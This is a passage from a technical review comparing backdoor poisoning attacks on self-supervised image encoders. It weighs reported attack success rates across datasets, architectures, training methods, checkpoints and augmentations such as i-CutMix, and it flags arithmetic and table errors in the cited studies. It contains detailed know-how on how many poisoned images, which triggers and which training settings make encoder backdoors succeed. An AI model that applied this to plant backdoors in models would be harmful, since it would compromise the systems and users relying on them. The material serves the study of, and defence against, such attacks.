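On ImageNet-100, the experiments therefore run from 5% of the target class to all of it. At the top of that range, every Rottweiler image used in training contains the trigger. The encoder then has no examples from which to learn that Rottweilers can appear without the square, which could account for part of the steep rise between 0.5% and 1%. Because each class makes up 1% of ImageNet-100 and 10% of CIFAR-10, an attack that alters only images of one class can't exceed those rates.

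Later attacks needed less poison. Noisy Alignment passed 50% on ImageNet-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.2% (about 250 images) and reached about 95% at 1%. The 0.05% limit is therefore specific to SSL-Backdoor and shouldn't be read as a general threshold below which encoders are safe.

For CTRL on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report an ASR of almost 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which they equate with 100 of the 50,000 training images. But 0.5% of 50,000 is 250, and 100 images would be 0.2%. They cite this result as a sign that the attack is practical, so an error by a factor of 2.5 matters, whichever figure is wrong. On CIFAR-100, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 images, gave an ASR of 12%, well above the clean encoder's rate of about 1%.

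The no-label attacks use much higher poisoning rates. Wang and colleagues tested rates from 2% to 10% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and found attack success above 50% at every rate. Even poisoning 2% of the training set takes as many images as about a fifth of a class.

### Why the two benchmarks are different tests

CTRL shows the largest gap between the benchmarks, with success rates of 62% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100. The paper's abstract doesn't name a dataset for its figure of at least 99%, which is 60 to 80 points above the ImageNet-100 results. That figure comes from CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, using a test-time trigger five times as strong as the one in the training images. In the main results, the test-time trigger was twice as strong as the training one.

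The datasets differ in their number of classes, which affects the scoring a little because Li and colleagues counted all test images, including those already in the target class. If those images all stay in their class, the 61.9% for BYOL on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 57.7% of the other images. With 100 classes, the correction is less than one point. More importantly, a larger set of classes includes more alternatives to the target that a triggered image could be assigned to. "Truck" in CIFAR-10 has one similar class, "automobile", but a dog breed in ImageNet-100 may have several, and an image that the trigger has moved most of the way to the target can be classified as one of them instead.

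CIFAR-100 helps test this explanation because it has as many classes as ImageNet-100 but the same image size and number of images as CIFAR-10. CTRL reached 68.8% on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, 42.3% with BYOL and 83.9% with SimSiam. The SimSiam result is higher than on CIFAR-10, and the SimCLR result is more than three times the one on ImageNet-100. The number of classes alone therefore can't explain CTRL's poor results on ImageNet-100, except perhaps with BYOL, where most of the drop from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-100 already appears on CIFAR-100.

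Image size is harder to assess because papers use the name "ImageNet-100" for different things. Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels. Saha and colleagues don't state their resolution, but it must have been much higher, since their 50-pixel trigger would cover 61% of an image that small. At 224 by 224, a common size for ImageNet, the trigger would cover 5%.

The encoders also differed in quality. With SimCLR, the CTRL encoder had a clean accuracy of 42.2% on ImageNet-100, compared with 70.1% for the one in the Noisy Alignment experiments. The 42.2% may be too high, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on 50 test images per class, which is all that ImageNet-100 has. Small images contain less detail to learn from, and a trigger may be harder to link to a class that the encoder has learned poorly.

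By the formula above, a 1% poison rate also covers a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class but an entire ImageNet-100 class, so attacks at the same rate are not equivalent. CTRL and BLTO both used 1% on both datasets. CTRL did worse on ImageNet-100 even though it poisoned ten times the share of the target class, so too little poison is unlikely to be the reason. BLTO did better on ImageNet-100, with a success rate of at least 96%. The larger class share, the different target class and the switch to a ResNet-34 could all have contributed.

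The no-label attacks have a default poisoning rate of 6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet-100, but both rates amount to about 60% of one class. Chen and colleagues probably followed a similar rule for Noisy Alignment. They state a rate of 0.5% for both datasets but report about 650 poisoned images for ImageNet-100 and 2,500 for CIFAR-10, each of which is about half a class. Since 2,500 images is 5% of CIFAR-10, the stated rate understates the poison used on that dataset by a factor of ten.

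These two papers also show that attacks don't always succeed less often on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10. Noisy Alignment's success rate fell from 85.6% on CIFAR-10 to 64.8% on ImageNet-100 with SimCLR, but rose from 79.9% to 97.1% with SimSiam. The rate for contrastive selection fell from 88.2% to 74.5% with SimCLR, but rose from 41.4% to 72.4% with BYOL. An attack's success rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its rate on the other.

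### The high scores of later attacks

CorruptEncoder has some of the better evidence for a high attack success rate (ASR). Zhang and colleagues added 650 composite images to ImageNet-100, made from only three pictures of the target class, and reached an ASR of 96.2% with MoCo v2. They averaged three trials but don't report how much the trials differed. With probes trained on other datasets, the ASR was 89.9% on a different set of 100 ImageNet classes, 89% on flowers and 72.1% on pets. The target class changed with each dataset, so the lower result for pets could reflect the breed they chose, the Havanese, as much as the dataset.

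CorruptEncoder reports results for four targets on the second set of ImageNet classes, with success rates from 84.3% for ski masks to 99.4% for Komondors, another dog breed. That spread is much narrower than SSL-Backdoor's, although four classes are a small sample and averaging three trials removes some of the chance variation. The attack also worked with other pretraining data. With MoCo v2, the ASR was 93.4% after pretraining on MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 93.2% after pretraining on SUN397, a collection of places. These results make it unlikely that the attack depends on a lucky choice of dataset.

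Chen and colleagues could have reported higher success rates for Noisy Alignment than those in their main results. Each composite places the triggered photograph to the left of, to the right of, above or below the target photograph, and they choose the position at random. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, this gave a success rate of 84.8%, whereas using any one of the four layouts throughout gave about 98%. They preferred the random version because they expected it to generalize better. In a separate test with SimSiam, they attacked several classes at once, each with its own trigger. The success rate was 97% to 98% with two targets and 93% to 94% with four, so several of these attacks seem to work in the same encoder.

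The no-label scores call for more caution. An attacker without labels can't choose a target class in advance, so Wang and colleagues counted success towards whichever class received the most triggered images. Choosing the class afterwards can only raise the score, but the effect seems small, since poisoning randomly selected images gave at most 15% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet-100 under the same rule.

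The choice of clustering result is a greater concern. The algorithm starts from random positions, and across ten attempts on CIFAR-10 the share of selected images that belonged to one class varied widely, sometimes falling to about 20%. The main table uses a selection in which that share was 86.9%, and the paper elsewhere presents this selection as an example of a good one. It produced an ASR of 98.8% with SimCLR but between 20% and 48% with the other three training methods. Contrastive selection has no random start, so its results don't depend on a lucky starting point.

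Readers cannot use the table to rank the attacks because the encoders vary too much. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10 alone, the clean accuracy of the poisoned encoders was 68% in the Noisy Alignment experiments, 80% for CTRL, 86% for contrastive selection and 90% for BLTO.

Similar clean accuracy doesn't guarantee similar vulnerability either. Sun and colleagues tested BLTO on CIFAR-10 with different values of SimCLR's temperature, a routine setting (τ) in its training objective. Clean accuracy stayed at about 90%, but the ASR was 10.2% at a temperature of 0.1, 12.2% at 0.2, 26.8% at 0.5 and 81.9% at 0.8. The lowest figure is about what chance would give with CIFAR-10's ten classes. None of these matches the 91.3% in the main results, which don't list a temperature. A low temperature makes SimCLR push hardest against the most similar images, which could break up the cluster of poisoned ones.

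## Comparisons across architectures, model sizes and training objectives

The encoders people download today usually differ from a ResNet-18 in architecture and size, and often in training objective. A comparison between two encoders can isolate one of these differences only if the other two stay fixed, and very few experiments do this.

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative set of comparisons in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. They needed several kinds of poisoned encoder to test a defence. Two of the researchers had worked on SSL-Backdoor, and the team reused its patch attack on ImageNet-100 with the same ten pairs of target class and trigger. For each encoder, they averaged the results of five linear probes trained on 1% of the labels, which reduces the effect of chance in the evaluation but not in the pretraining.

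| Encoder | Training method | Poison rate | Clean accuracy | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 50.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-18 | BYOL | 0.5% | 66.5% | 0.5% | 42.0% |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 70.6% | 0.5% | 34.5% |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3 | 1% | 70.7% | 0.5% | 51.2% |

### The same ResNet-18 with two training methods

With the architecture and size fixed, switching from MoCo v2 to BYOL almost tripled the attack success rate (ASR). BYOL produced more false positives for all ten pairs except laptops. In earlier experiments by Saha and colleagues, BYOL's ASR was also about three times MoCo v2's, whether the probe was trained on 1% or 10% of the labels.

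Saha and colleagues trained the BYOL probes for 500 epochs and the MoCo v2 probes for 40, with different optimizers. In the newer comparison, Tejankar and colleagues used one probe recipe for both methods, so differences in probe training can't explain their result. The pretraining still differed in more than the objective, so the experiment shows that the training method as a whole matters a great deal, and the objective is the most obvious candidate for the cause.

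BYOL and MoCo v2 also differ on a measurement that doesn't involve a probe. The defence, PatchSearch, groups the training images by their features and looks for a small patch that strongly influences which group an image falls into. It then pastes the patch onto other images and counts how many of them move into that group. With BYOL, 99.5% of the 20 most suspicious images were poisoned, compared with 52.5% for MoCo v2. The trigger evidently influenced the BYOL features themselves more strongly.

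Results for individual classes are much less stable than the averages. Both teams used the same ten pairs of class and trigger and the same pretraining code for ResNet-18, so their results show how well the result for each pair repeats. For MoCo v2, the two rankings of the pairs have a correlation of 0.83, with tabby cats first and lobsters second both times. This is good evidence that some pairs are easier targets under MoCo v2. For BYOL, the correlation is only 0.27. The ASR for vacuum cleaners rose from 5.8% to 64.8%, while that for laptops fell from 36.8% to 7.2%. Chance in pretraining, a different selection of poisoned images or the new probe recipe could have caused these changes. A comparison of two architectures based on one class and one run could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

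BYOL is not more vulnerable in general, and the ranking of training methods seems to depend on the attack and the setup. BYOL's higher rate would fit the argument by Sun and colleagues that pushing images apart, which MoCo v2 does and BYOL doesn't, weakens the association between trigger and class. When they ran SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100, it reached 13.9% with BYOL and 13.1% with SimSiam, which also doesn't push images apart, but only 6.2% with SimCLR, which does. But when Li and colleagues ran their version of SSL-Backdoor, SimCLR had the highest rate at 10.2%, followed by BYOL at 7.6% and SimSiam at 5.5%. Their own attack, CTRL, also did better with SimCLR than with BYOL on CIFAR-10.

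The success of other attacks varies less between methods. Zhang and colleagues compared MoCo v2 with MSF on three pretraining datasets. CorruptEncoder's ASR with MSF was 93.5% on MS COCO and 99.8% on SUN397, compared with about 93% on both with MoCo v2. On one set of 100 ImageNet classes, it was 91.0% with MSF and 96.9% with MoCo v2. Neither method was consistently more vulnerable, and the largest difference was under seven points. However, every ASR was above 90%, which left little room for a larger difference.

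Sun and colleagues also tested BLTO on MoCo, but they seem to have swapped the values of two tables in their appendix. As printed, the MoCo table gives an encoder without a backdoor an ASR of 90.9%, which makes no sense on CIFAR-10. The other table lists BLTO's ASR at four values of SimCLR's temperature, rising from 10.2% to 81.9%. Exchanging the two sets of values gives the clean MoCo encoder an ASR of 10.2%, about chance level. It also makes the SimCLR result at a temperature of 0.2 match the paper's main result exactly, in both clean accuracy and ASR. On this reading, BLTO reached an ASR of 81.9% on MoCo, compared with 26.8% for CTRL and 12.2% for SSL-Backdoor. BLTO's ASR on SimCLR also exceeded 90% at every temperature, so the strong effect of temperature in the printed table is almost certainly an error.

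### What the vision transformer results can show

The ViT-B encoder trained by Tejankar and colleagues had an ASR of 34.5%, so vision transformers are not immune to this attack. It also produced more false positives than the ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 for all ten pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The reason for the difference is harder to identify, because any of several changes could have raised the success rate. ViT-B has about eight times as many parameters as ResNet-18 and processes images differently. The training method also changed, to MoCo v3, which still pushes different images apart but adds a prediction step like BYOL's. The researchers also used batches of 1,024 images instead of 256 and a different recipe for training the probes. Switching the training method on a ResNet-18 had an even larger effect, and the BYOL-trained ResNet-18 produced more false positives than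 the transformer for seven of the ten pairs.

A ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v3 on the same ten poisoned datasets would help separate these explanations. If its ASR were close to 34%, the training method would probably account for most of the gap. If it stayed near 14%, the architecture or size would be the likelier cause. One ViT-B run took about 16 hours on four consumer graphics cards, or 64 GPU-hours, so ten would take about 640. Ten runs of the much smaller ResNet-18 should take less than that, which many university groups could manage.

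The size of the gap also depends on the poison rate. When Tejankar and colleagues doubled the rate from 0.5% to 1%, the transformer's ASR rose by half, to 51.2%. Saha and colleagues had found that the same increase raised the ASR of a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 from 9.3% to 34.0%. The transformer's ASR is therefore two to four times the ResNet-18's at 0.5%, depending on which team's ResNet result is used, but only one and a half times at 1%. An experiment at a single poison rate could make the two encoders look very different or fairly similar.

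Strengthening the trigger raised ASR less than poisoning more images did. The researchers pasted five copies of the patch onto each poisoned image, covering about a quarter of it instead of 5%, and the transformer's ASR rose from 34.5% to 40.3%. The original patch was apparently not much too weak for this encoder, though the researchers tested only two strengths.

Sun and colleagues trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, on ImageNet-100 with BLTO's poison and compared it with a ResNet-34 of nearly the same size (about 21 million parameters). The ASR was 82.7% for the transformer and 96.5% for the ResNet. The transformer was therefore less vulnerable, the opposite of the result with SSL-Backdoor.

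That test favours the ResNet, because the researchers had optimized the trigger on a ResNet-34. The 14-point drop may only show that a trigger works best on the architecture it was designed for. The transformer was also a weaker encoder, with a clean accuracy of 63.4% against 71.3%, and the comparison used a single target class, "nautilus". The two experiments show that patch and optimized triggers can both work on transformers, but not whether a transformer is more or less vulnerable than a convolutional network of the same size and training.

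### Masked autoencoders and other objectives without view matching

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images instead of matching views. Saha and colleagues trained one with a ViT-B encoder, hiding 75% of each image, and the attack produced an average of only 82 false positives, an ASR of 1.7%. It still had some effect, since clean encoders averaged about 13 false positives and poisoned ones reached 291 for gas masks and 180 for ambulances. Unlike in some MSF runs, the poison caused no hidden loss of accuracy, as the poisoned and clean encoders both classified about 55% of images with the trigger correctly.

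The difference between the MAE and contrastive results could be due to the training objective or to fine-tuning. MAE features did badly with a linear probe at 1% of the labels, so the whole MAE encoder was fine-tuned on clean labeled images, which might have removed the backdoor. Architecture could also explain the difference, because all the contrastive encoders were ResNet-18s.

Architecture is unlikely to explain the difference between MoCo v3 and MAE, since ViT-B learned the backdoor readily under MoCo v3's contrastive objective. Tejankar and colleagues also fine-tuned MoCo v3 and MAE encoders on 1% of the labels. MoCo v3 still produced 686 false positives (an ASR of 13.9%), well below its linear-probe result, while MAE produced 98 (2.0%). Fine-tuning therefore weakens the backdoor but can't account for the whole difference between the objectives.

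The comparison is flawed because the MoCo v3 figure averages all ten target classes, while the MAE figure covers only Rottweilers, tabby cats, ambulances and laptops. These four classes don't seem to be unusually hard targets. With a linear probe, MoCo v3 averaged 1,672 false positives on them, close to its ten-class average of 1,709. For MoCo v3 to match MAE's 98 on these four classes after fine-tuning, the other six would have to average 1,078. Fine-tuning would then have removed 94% of the false positives on the four classes but only 38% on the other six. That is possible but unlikely, so the choice of classes probably doesn't explain the sevenfold gap.

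The difference in fine-tuning is a more serious problem. The MAE encoders had 90 epochs and the MoCo v3 encoders only 30, so the MAE encoders had three times as long to unlearn the trigger. The MAE encoders also passed the classifier an average of their outputs over all patches of the image, while the MoCo v3 encoders passed it a single summary output. A small trigger might have less influence on the average than on a summary that can concentrate on one spot.

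The augmentations used in fine-tuning also matter somewhat. MAE averaged 63 false positives when the researchers blended images together, pasted pieces of one image into another and erased random areas, and 98 when they did not. Saha and colleagues had used similar augmentations and averaged 68 for the same four classes. Because the two results are so close, MAE's low count is unlikely to be due to chance.

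The most likely reason this patch attack works much less well on MAE is MAE's objective. If a trigger is partly hidden, the encoder can reconstruct the rest from the visible part without connecting it to a Rottweiler. Poison designed for reconstruction might still work better, since Saha and colleagues devised SSL-Backdoor with view matching in mind. Fitting a linear probe with more labels to a poisoned MAE encoder would show whether the backdoor forms in pretraining and disappears in fine-tuning, or never forms.

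Two older methods, Jigsaw and RotNet, allow a comparison without fine-tuning. Jigsaw trains a network to work out the arrangement of shuffled image pieces, and RotNet trains it to work out how far an image has been turned. Neither method matches views. Saha and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with both. With linear probes, the poisoned encoders averaged 58 and 63 false positives, respectively, compared with 47 and 49 for clean encoders. This only weakly supports the view-matching explanation, because the encoders were poor. Their clean accuracy was about 20% with 1% of the labels, and an encoder that barely recognizes Rottweilers has little to associate with a trigger.

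The poison did affect RotNet, however. With probes trained on 10% of the labels, its accuracy on triggered images was 34.6% for clean encoders and 26.6% for poisoned ones, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 40%. The trigger damaged its predictions without moving images into the target class, so the effect did not show up in the ASR. One possible reason for the damage is that the patch turns with the image. The encoder can therefore predict a poisoned image's rotation from the patch, and it may learn to rely on the patch at the expense of the object. Jigsaw showed no such damage, with 31.2% for clean encoders and 30.5% for poisoned ones.

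DINOv3 combines view matching with the prediction of hidden patches, so these results don't show how vulnerable it would be. Testing this would require training encoders on the same poisoned images with each objective separately and with both together.

### Tests on other convolutional networks

Li and colleagues tested CTRL on three other networks, all smaller than ResNet-18 and designed to use little computation. They trained each with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues tested BLTO on the same three networks and several more, also with SimCLR. The clean accuracies in the table are for the poisoned encoders.

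| Encoder | CTRL, clean accuracy | CTRL, ASR | BLTO, clean accuracy | BLTO, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.5% | 85.3% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 76.4% | 79.8% | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| SqueezeNet | 74.7% | 54.8% | 79.1% | 88.9% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 76.2% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-34 | – | – | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| RegNetX | – | – | 87.5% | 93.4% |
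| RegNetY | – | – | 89.3% | 86.8% |

In Li and colleagues' table, CTRL's attack success rate is 47 points lower on ShuffleNet-V2 (38.3%) than on ResNet-18. This contradicts their conclusion that CTRL is insensitive to the choice of encoder, for which they cite the 79.8% on MobileNet-V2 as an example. The results do support the narrower claim that CTRL has some effect on all four networks, since even 38.3% is nearly four times the rate expected from chance on CIFAR-10.

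Encoder quality can't explain the spread in attack success. MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 had almost the same clean accuracy, but the attack succeeded twice as often on MobileNet-V2. Chance might account for part of the difference, given that apparently identical CTRL runs on CIFAR-100 differed by 20 to 30 points. The trigger's strength, which the researchers kept the same for every network, might also contribute.

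BLTO's success rates look far more stable, varying by less than seven percentage points across eight networks. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack transfers well between architectures. But Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's triggers also fooled clean encoders, so the success rates could be similar across architectures whether or not the poisoning worked.

Sun and colleagues do list success rates of about 10% for encoders without a backdoor, which would contradict those tests if the images contained BLTO's trigger. They don't say whether the images did, and correct predictions on ordinary images would give the same figure if the count includes the truck images. The missing control requires only testing a clean encoder of each architecture on the same triggered images. Without it, the table shows that BLTO's triggers transfer between networks but doesn't show that the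 backdoors transfer.

Zhang and colleagues describe CorruptEncoder as agnostic to the encoder architecture, the training method and the size of the pretraining dataset. Their charts show high success rates across all three but don't list the values. Their crop analysis gives some reason to expect these high rates, but CTRL's results show that networks trained on the same poisoned images can differ widely in how strongly they learn the link between the trigger and the target class.

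### Varying size alone

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of model size within one architecture family when they compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. They used the same training method, dataset and target class for all three networks, which have about 11, 21 and 24 million parameters. BLTO's ASR was 91.3%, 90.7% and 90.8%, respectively.

This flat result may not show whether size affects how readily a network learns a backdoor, because it comes from the same CIFAR-10 triggers that seem to work on clean encoders. The networks also differ in more than size, since ResNet-50 uses a different type of building block from the other two and produces four times as many features. The range of sizes is also narrow, with the largest network having about twice as many parameters as the smallest. By comparison, ViT-B has eight times as many parameters as ResNet-18, and the distilled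 DINOv3 encoders in common use have up to nearly thirty times as many.

The available results don't show how model size affects the vulnerability of vision transformers to poisoning. Sun and colleagues used only ViT-S and Tejankar and colleagues only ViT-B, and the two studies had different attacks, poison rates and training methods. The difference between 82.7% for ViT-S and 34.5% for ViT-B therefore doesn't mean that larger transformers are safer.

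Theory also doesn't settle whether larger encoders are more or less vulnerable to poisoning. A larger encoder might learn rare patterns more easily and so need fewer poisoned images. But it might also form better features of the object itself and depend less on a patch that appears in only half of the target images. Researchers could test this by training ViT-S, ViT-B and a larger ViT with one contrastive method on the same poisoned dataset, using SSL-Backdoor or another attack whose triggers have little effect on clean encoders. They would need several pretraining runs at each size and more than one poison rate, because chance and the amount of poison can both change which encoder appears more vulnerable.

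## Training length and augmentation

The comparisons between architectures and training methods mostly used encoders from the end of pretraining. But a backdoor can strengthen or weaken during pretraining while the encoder's accuracy keeps improving. Attack success also depends on augmentation, the random changes that create different views of an image.

### Attack success during a run

Tejankar and colleagues tested a saved copy (a checkpoint) of each of two BYOL encoders after every 20 epochs of a 200-epoch run. Both encoders were ResNet-18s with a 0.5% poison rate. The target class was Rottweilers for one and ambulances for the other.

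| Epoch | Rottweiler, clean accuracy | Rottweiler, FP | Rottweiler, ASR | Ambulance, clean accuracy | Ambulance, FP | Ambulance, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.2% | 73 | 1.5% | 26.9% | 68 | 1.4% |
| 40 | 43.6% | 392 | 7.9% | 43.3% | 66 | 1.3% |
| 60 | 53.1% | 3,145 | 63.5% | 53.0% | 285 | 5.7% |
| 80 | 58.3% | 1,787 | 36.1% | 58.0% | 262 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 60.9% | 2,690 | 54.3% | 61.4% | 1,042 | 21.0% |
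| 120 | 62.9% | 2,118 | 42.8% | 63.1% | 804 | 16.2% |
| 140 | 64.2% | 1,675 | 33.8% | 64.6% | 909 | 18.4% |
| 160 | 65.8% | 1,420 | 28.7% | 66.1% | 705 | 14.2% |
| 180 | 66.3% | 1,896 | 38.3% | 66.9% | 801 | 16.2% |
| 200 | 66.4% | 1,927 | 38.9% | 66.8% | 896 | 18.1% |

At epoch 20, neither encoder had much of a backdoor. The Rottweiler encoder put 73 triggered images in the target class, but it also put 59 untriggered images there. At epoch 60, its attack success rate (ASR) was 63.5%, the highest of the run. The rate then fell by more than half before partly recovering, while clean accuracy rose steadily. The ambulance backdoor formed later and strengthened most between epochs 80 and 100.

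These sudden jumps are compatible with the finding by Li and colleagues that the training error on poisoned images falls gradually, at about the same pace as on clean ones. An image counts towards the ASR only once it crosses the boundary into the target class, so the trigger's influence can grow for many epochs with little effect on the ASR, and then thousands of images can cross within a short time.

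Measuring an attack only at the final checkpoint can give a misleading estimate of its strength. Between epochs 160 and 200, the Rottweiler encoder's attack success rate rose by 10 points, while its clean accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. The comparison between classes is even less stable. Rottweilers had 11 times as many false positives as ambulances at epoch 60, but less than twice as many at epoch 140. Each count is an average over five linear probes, so most of this variation probably comes from the encoder rather than from chance in the probes.

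The final scores of these two runs happen to be representative. From epoch 100 onwards, the average ASR was 39.5% for Rottweilers and 17.4% for ambulances, each within a percentage point of the final score. A group that tests only the last checkpoint can't know whether its score is also representative. Testing the last five checkpoints would require more linear probes but no more pretraining, so it would add little compute to most of these experiments.

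Late swings this small cannot explain the largest disagreements between research groups. With BYOL and vacuum cleaners, for example, the ASR differed by 59 points between the experiments of Saha and colleagues and the later experiments.

The checkpoint study covers one attack, one training method and two classes, with one run per class. It also can't show what would happen after epoch 200. Researchers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, as a run approaches its planned end. The smaller swings after epoch 100 might therefore reflect smaller weight changes rather than a backdoor that has stabilized. For the same reason, the epoch-60 checkpoint doesn't show what a run planned for 60 epochs would produce, and the epoch-200 checkpoint may differ from the same point in an 800-epoch run.

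### Epochs and dataset size

The published training schedules below range from 200 to 600 epochs. Epoch count is a poor measure of training length across datasets, because one epoch on ImageNet-100 includes about two and a half times as many images as one on CIFAR-10. The last column therefore multiplies epochs by training set size.

| Study | Dataset | Epochs | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
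| PoisonedEncoder | CIFAR-10 | 300 | 15 million |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 25 million |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 23 million |
| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 600 | 30 million |
| Tejankar and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 200 | 25 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, MoCo v2 | ImageNet-100 | 200 | 25 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, SimCLR | ImageNet-100 | 300 | 38 million |
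| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 300 | 34 million |

By this measure, the schedules are fairly similar. They are also short for the methods used. SimCLR and BYOL were originally trained for up to 1,000 epochs on the full ImageNet, and MoCo v2 for up to 800. Runs of that length process 1 billion to 1.3 billion images, 40 to 50 times as many as a 200-epoch run on ImageNet-100.

Training longer on the same data differs from training on more data because it repeats the same images. With N images, m of them poisoned, a run of E epochs processes images NE times in total and poisoned images mE times, so the poisoned share stays at m/N regardless of the number of epochs. If an attacker plants 650 images in ImageNet-100, a 200-epoch run processes poisoned images 130,000 times and an 800-epoch run 520,000 times, but in both cases they make up about one image in 200. Each repetition uses new random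 crops, so a longer run gives the encoder more chances to learn the association the attacker intended from the same few pictures.

A larger dataset adds clean images that the encoder has not processed before. If the attacker plants the same 650 images in the full ImageNet and the encoder processes 25 million images in total, counting repeats, it processes each poisoned image only about 20 times. Poisoned images then account for about 13,000 of the 25 million, or one in 2,000. An 800-epoch run on ImageNet-100 would therefore test the effect of repetition but give little evidence of how well an attack works in a web-scale dataset, where an encoder may process each image only two or three times.

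Repetition also complicates the comparison of supervised and contrastive backdoors. Li and colleagues trained supervised encoders for 20 epochs and contrastive encoders for 500 so that the two kinds would have similar accuracy. That choice was reasonable, but the contrastive encoders processed each poisoned image 25 times as often. Similar success rates therefore don't imply that both kinds of encoder learn a backdoor from the same number of repetitions.

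Many groups could run longer training. Training MoCo v2 for 800 epochs would take about 96 GPU-hours on the graphics cards that Saha and colleagues used. Several such runs, with checkpoints throughout, would show whether the ASR keeps fluctuating, settles or declines as training continues.

### Varying epochs and batch size

Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) varied the training settings in *PoisonedEncoder*, although their main attack targets preselected images and uses no trigger. They trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, by default for 300 epochs with batches of 512 images. Shorter pretraining made the attack less successful but also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the encoder. Training the classifier for fewer epochs had the same effects. This agrees with the early part of the BYOL runs, where the ambulance encoder at epoch 80 had an ASR of only 5.3% but was almost nine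 points less accurate than at the end of training.

The attack succeeded 80% of the time whether the batch size was 256, 512 or 1,024 images. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 also left the success rate at 80%, but a learning rate of 0.005 cut it to 50%. Liu and colleagues attribute that drop to a worse encoder, since accuracy also fell.

These percentages are imprecise because each comes from ten trials with one target image per trial. An 80% success rate means eight successes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Chance could easily produce the difference between eight successes and five. The experiment rules out a very large effect of batch size but not a moderate one.

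The researchers also built a version with a trigger, which reached an average ASR of 96.5% over ten trials at the default settings. Each of these trials uses many test images, so the ASR is a much better measurement. Repeating the epoch and batch size tests with this version would give far more precise answers for the same amount of pretraining.

### Mixing images

The augmentation i-CutMix pastes a random piece of one training image onto another. It also changes the training target so that the composite should match both source images in proportion to the area each covers. Tejankar and colleagues added i-CutMix to the training of four kinds of poisoned encoder.

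| Encoder and method | Poison rate | Clean accuracy without i-CutMix | Clean accuracy with i-CutMix | ASR without i-CutMix | ASR with i-CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 70.6% | 75.6% | 34.5% | 4.9% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 1% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 51.2% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 14.2% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5% | 66.5% | 67.0% | 42.0% | 7.4% |

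In all four cases, i-CutMix removed between 82% and 86% of the false positives. An effect this consistent across two architectures and three training methods is unlikely to be due to chance. Clean accuracy also rose, by about five points with both versions of MoCo. A developer might therefore use i-CutMix just to get a better encoder, and the standard experiment would then greatly overstate this attack's success.

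i-CutMix gave incomplete and uneven protection. With BYOL and laptops as the target class, false positives averaged 356 both with and without i-CutMix. With BYOL and gas masks, the ASR fell from 55.0% to 18.8%, which still indicates a serious backdoor. Even the average ASR of 4.9% for ViT-B is about 16 times the rate for a clean encoder trained with i-CutMix.

To find out which part of i-CutMix weakens the backdoor, the researchers trained several versions of the ViT-B encoder with Rottweiler as the target class.

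| Training | Clean accuracy | FP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No i-CutMix | 70.5% | 1,412 | 28.5% |
| Full i-CutMix | 75.6% | 268 | 5.4% |
| Pasted pieces, ordinary training target | 71.4% | 104 | 2.1% |
| Black rectangle instead of a piece | 71.5% | 1,333 | 26.9% |
| Random noise instead of a piece | 70.5% | 1,480 | 29.9% |

The pasted image content evidently weakens the backdoor. Covering the same kind of area with black or noise did almost nothing, so hiding part of the picture isn't enough. The weighted training target accounts for most of the accuracy gain but not for the protection, since the attack did even worse without it. These results come from one target class, but the three encoders with strong backdoors are within about three points of each other, which suggests chance had little effect.

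Tejankar and colleagues suggest that the pasted pieces force the encoder to rely on the whole image instead of small patches. They tested this by using their defence, PatchSearch, to measure how strongly small patches of ordinary images affected the features of clean encoders. With i-CutMix, the total influence of these patches fell by 71.3% for BYOL on a ResNet-18 and by 45.4% for MoCo v3 on ViT-B. None of these encoders had learned a trigger, so the result supports their explanation. But i-CutMix reduced the backdoor slightly more on ViT-B, even though the influence of ordinary patches fell much less there, so something else may also contribute.

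i-CutMix may move the trigger onto other images. The pasted pieces come from random training images, some of them poisoned, so a trigger will sometimes end up on a picture of a goose or a truck. With the ordinary training target, the encoder is trained to match the combined image to the goose, which should teach it to ignore the trigger. The weighted target also rewards a partial match to the Rottweiler photograph that supplied the piece, which could preserve some of the link between the trigger and Rottweilers. This would explain why the attack did worst without the weighting and why black rectangles and noise had no effect. Researchers could test this by pasting pieces only from images known to be clean.

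### Changing how training crops images

Zhang and colleagues retrained MoCo v2 encoders on CorruptEncoder's composite images with different augmentations, two of which changed the cropping. ContrastiveCrop chooses crops around what seems to be the main content of the image, and localized cropping takes the second crop from a slightly enlarged region around the first.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | ASR |
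|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| ContrastiveCrop | 62.1% | 90.8% |
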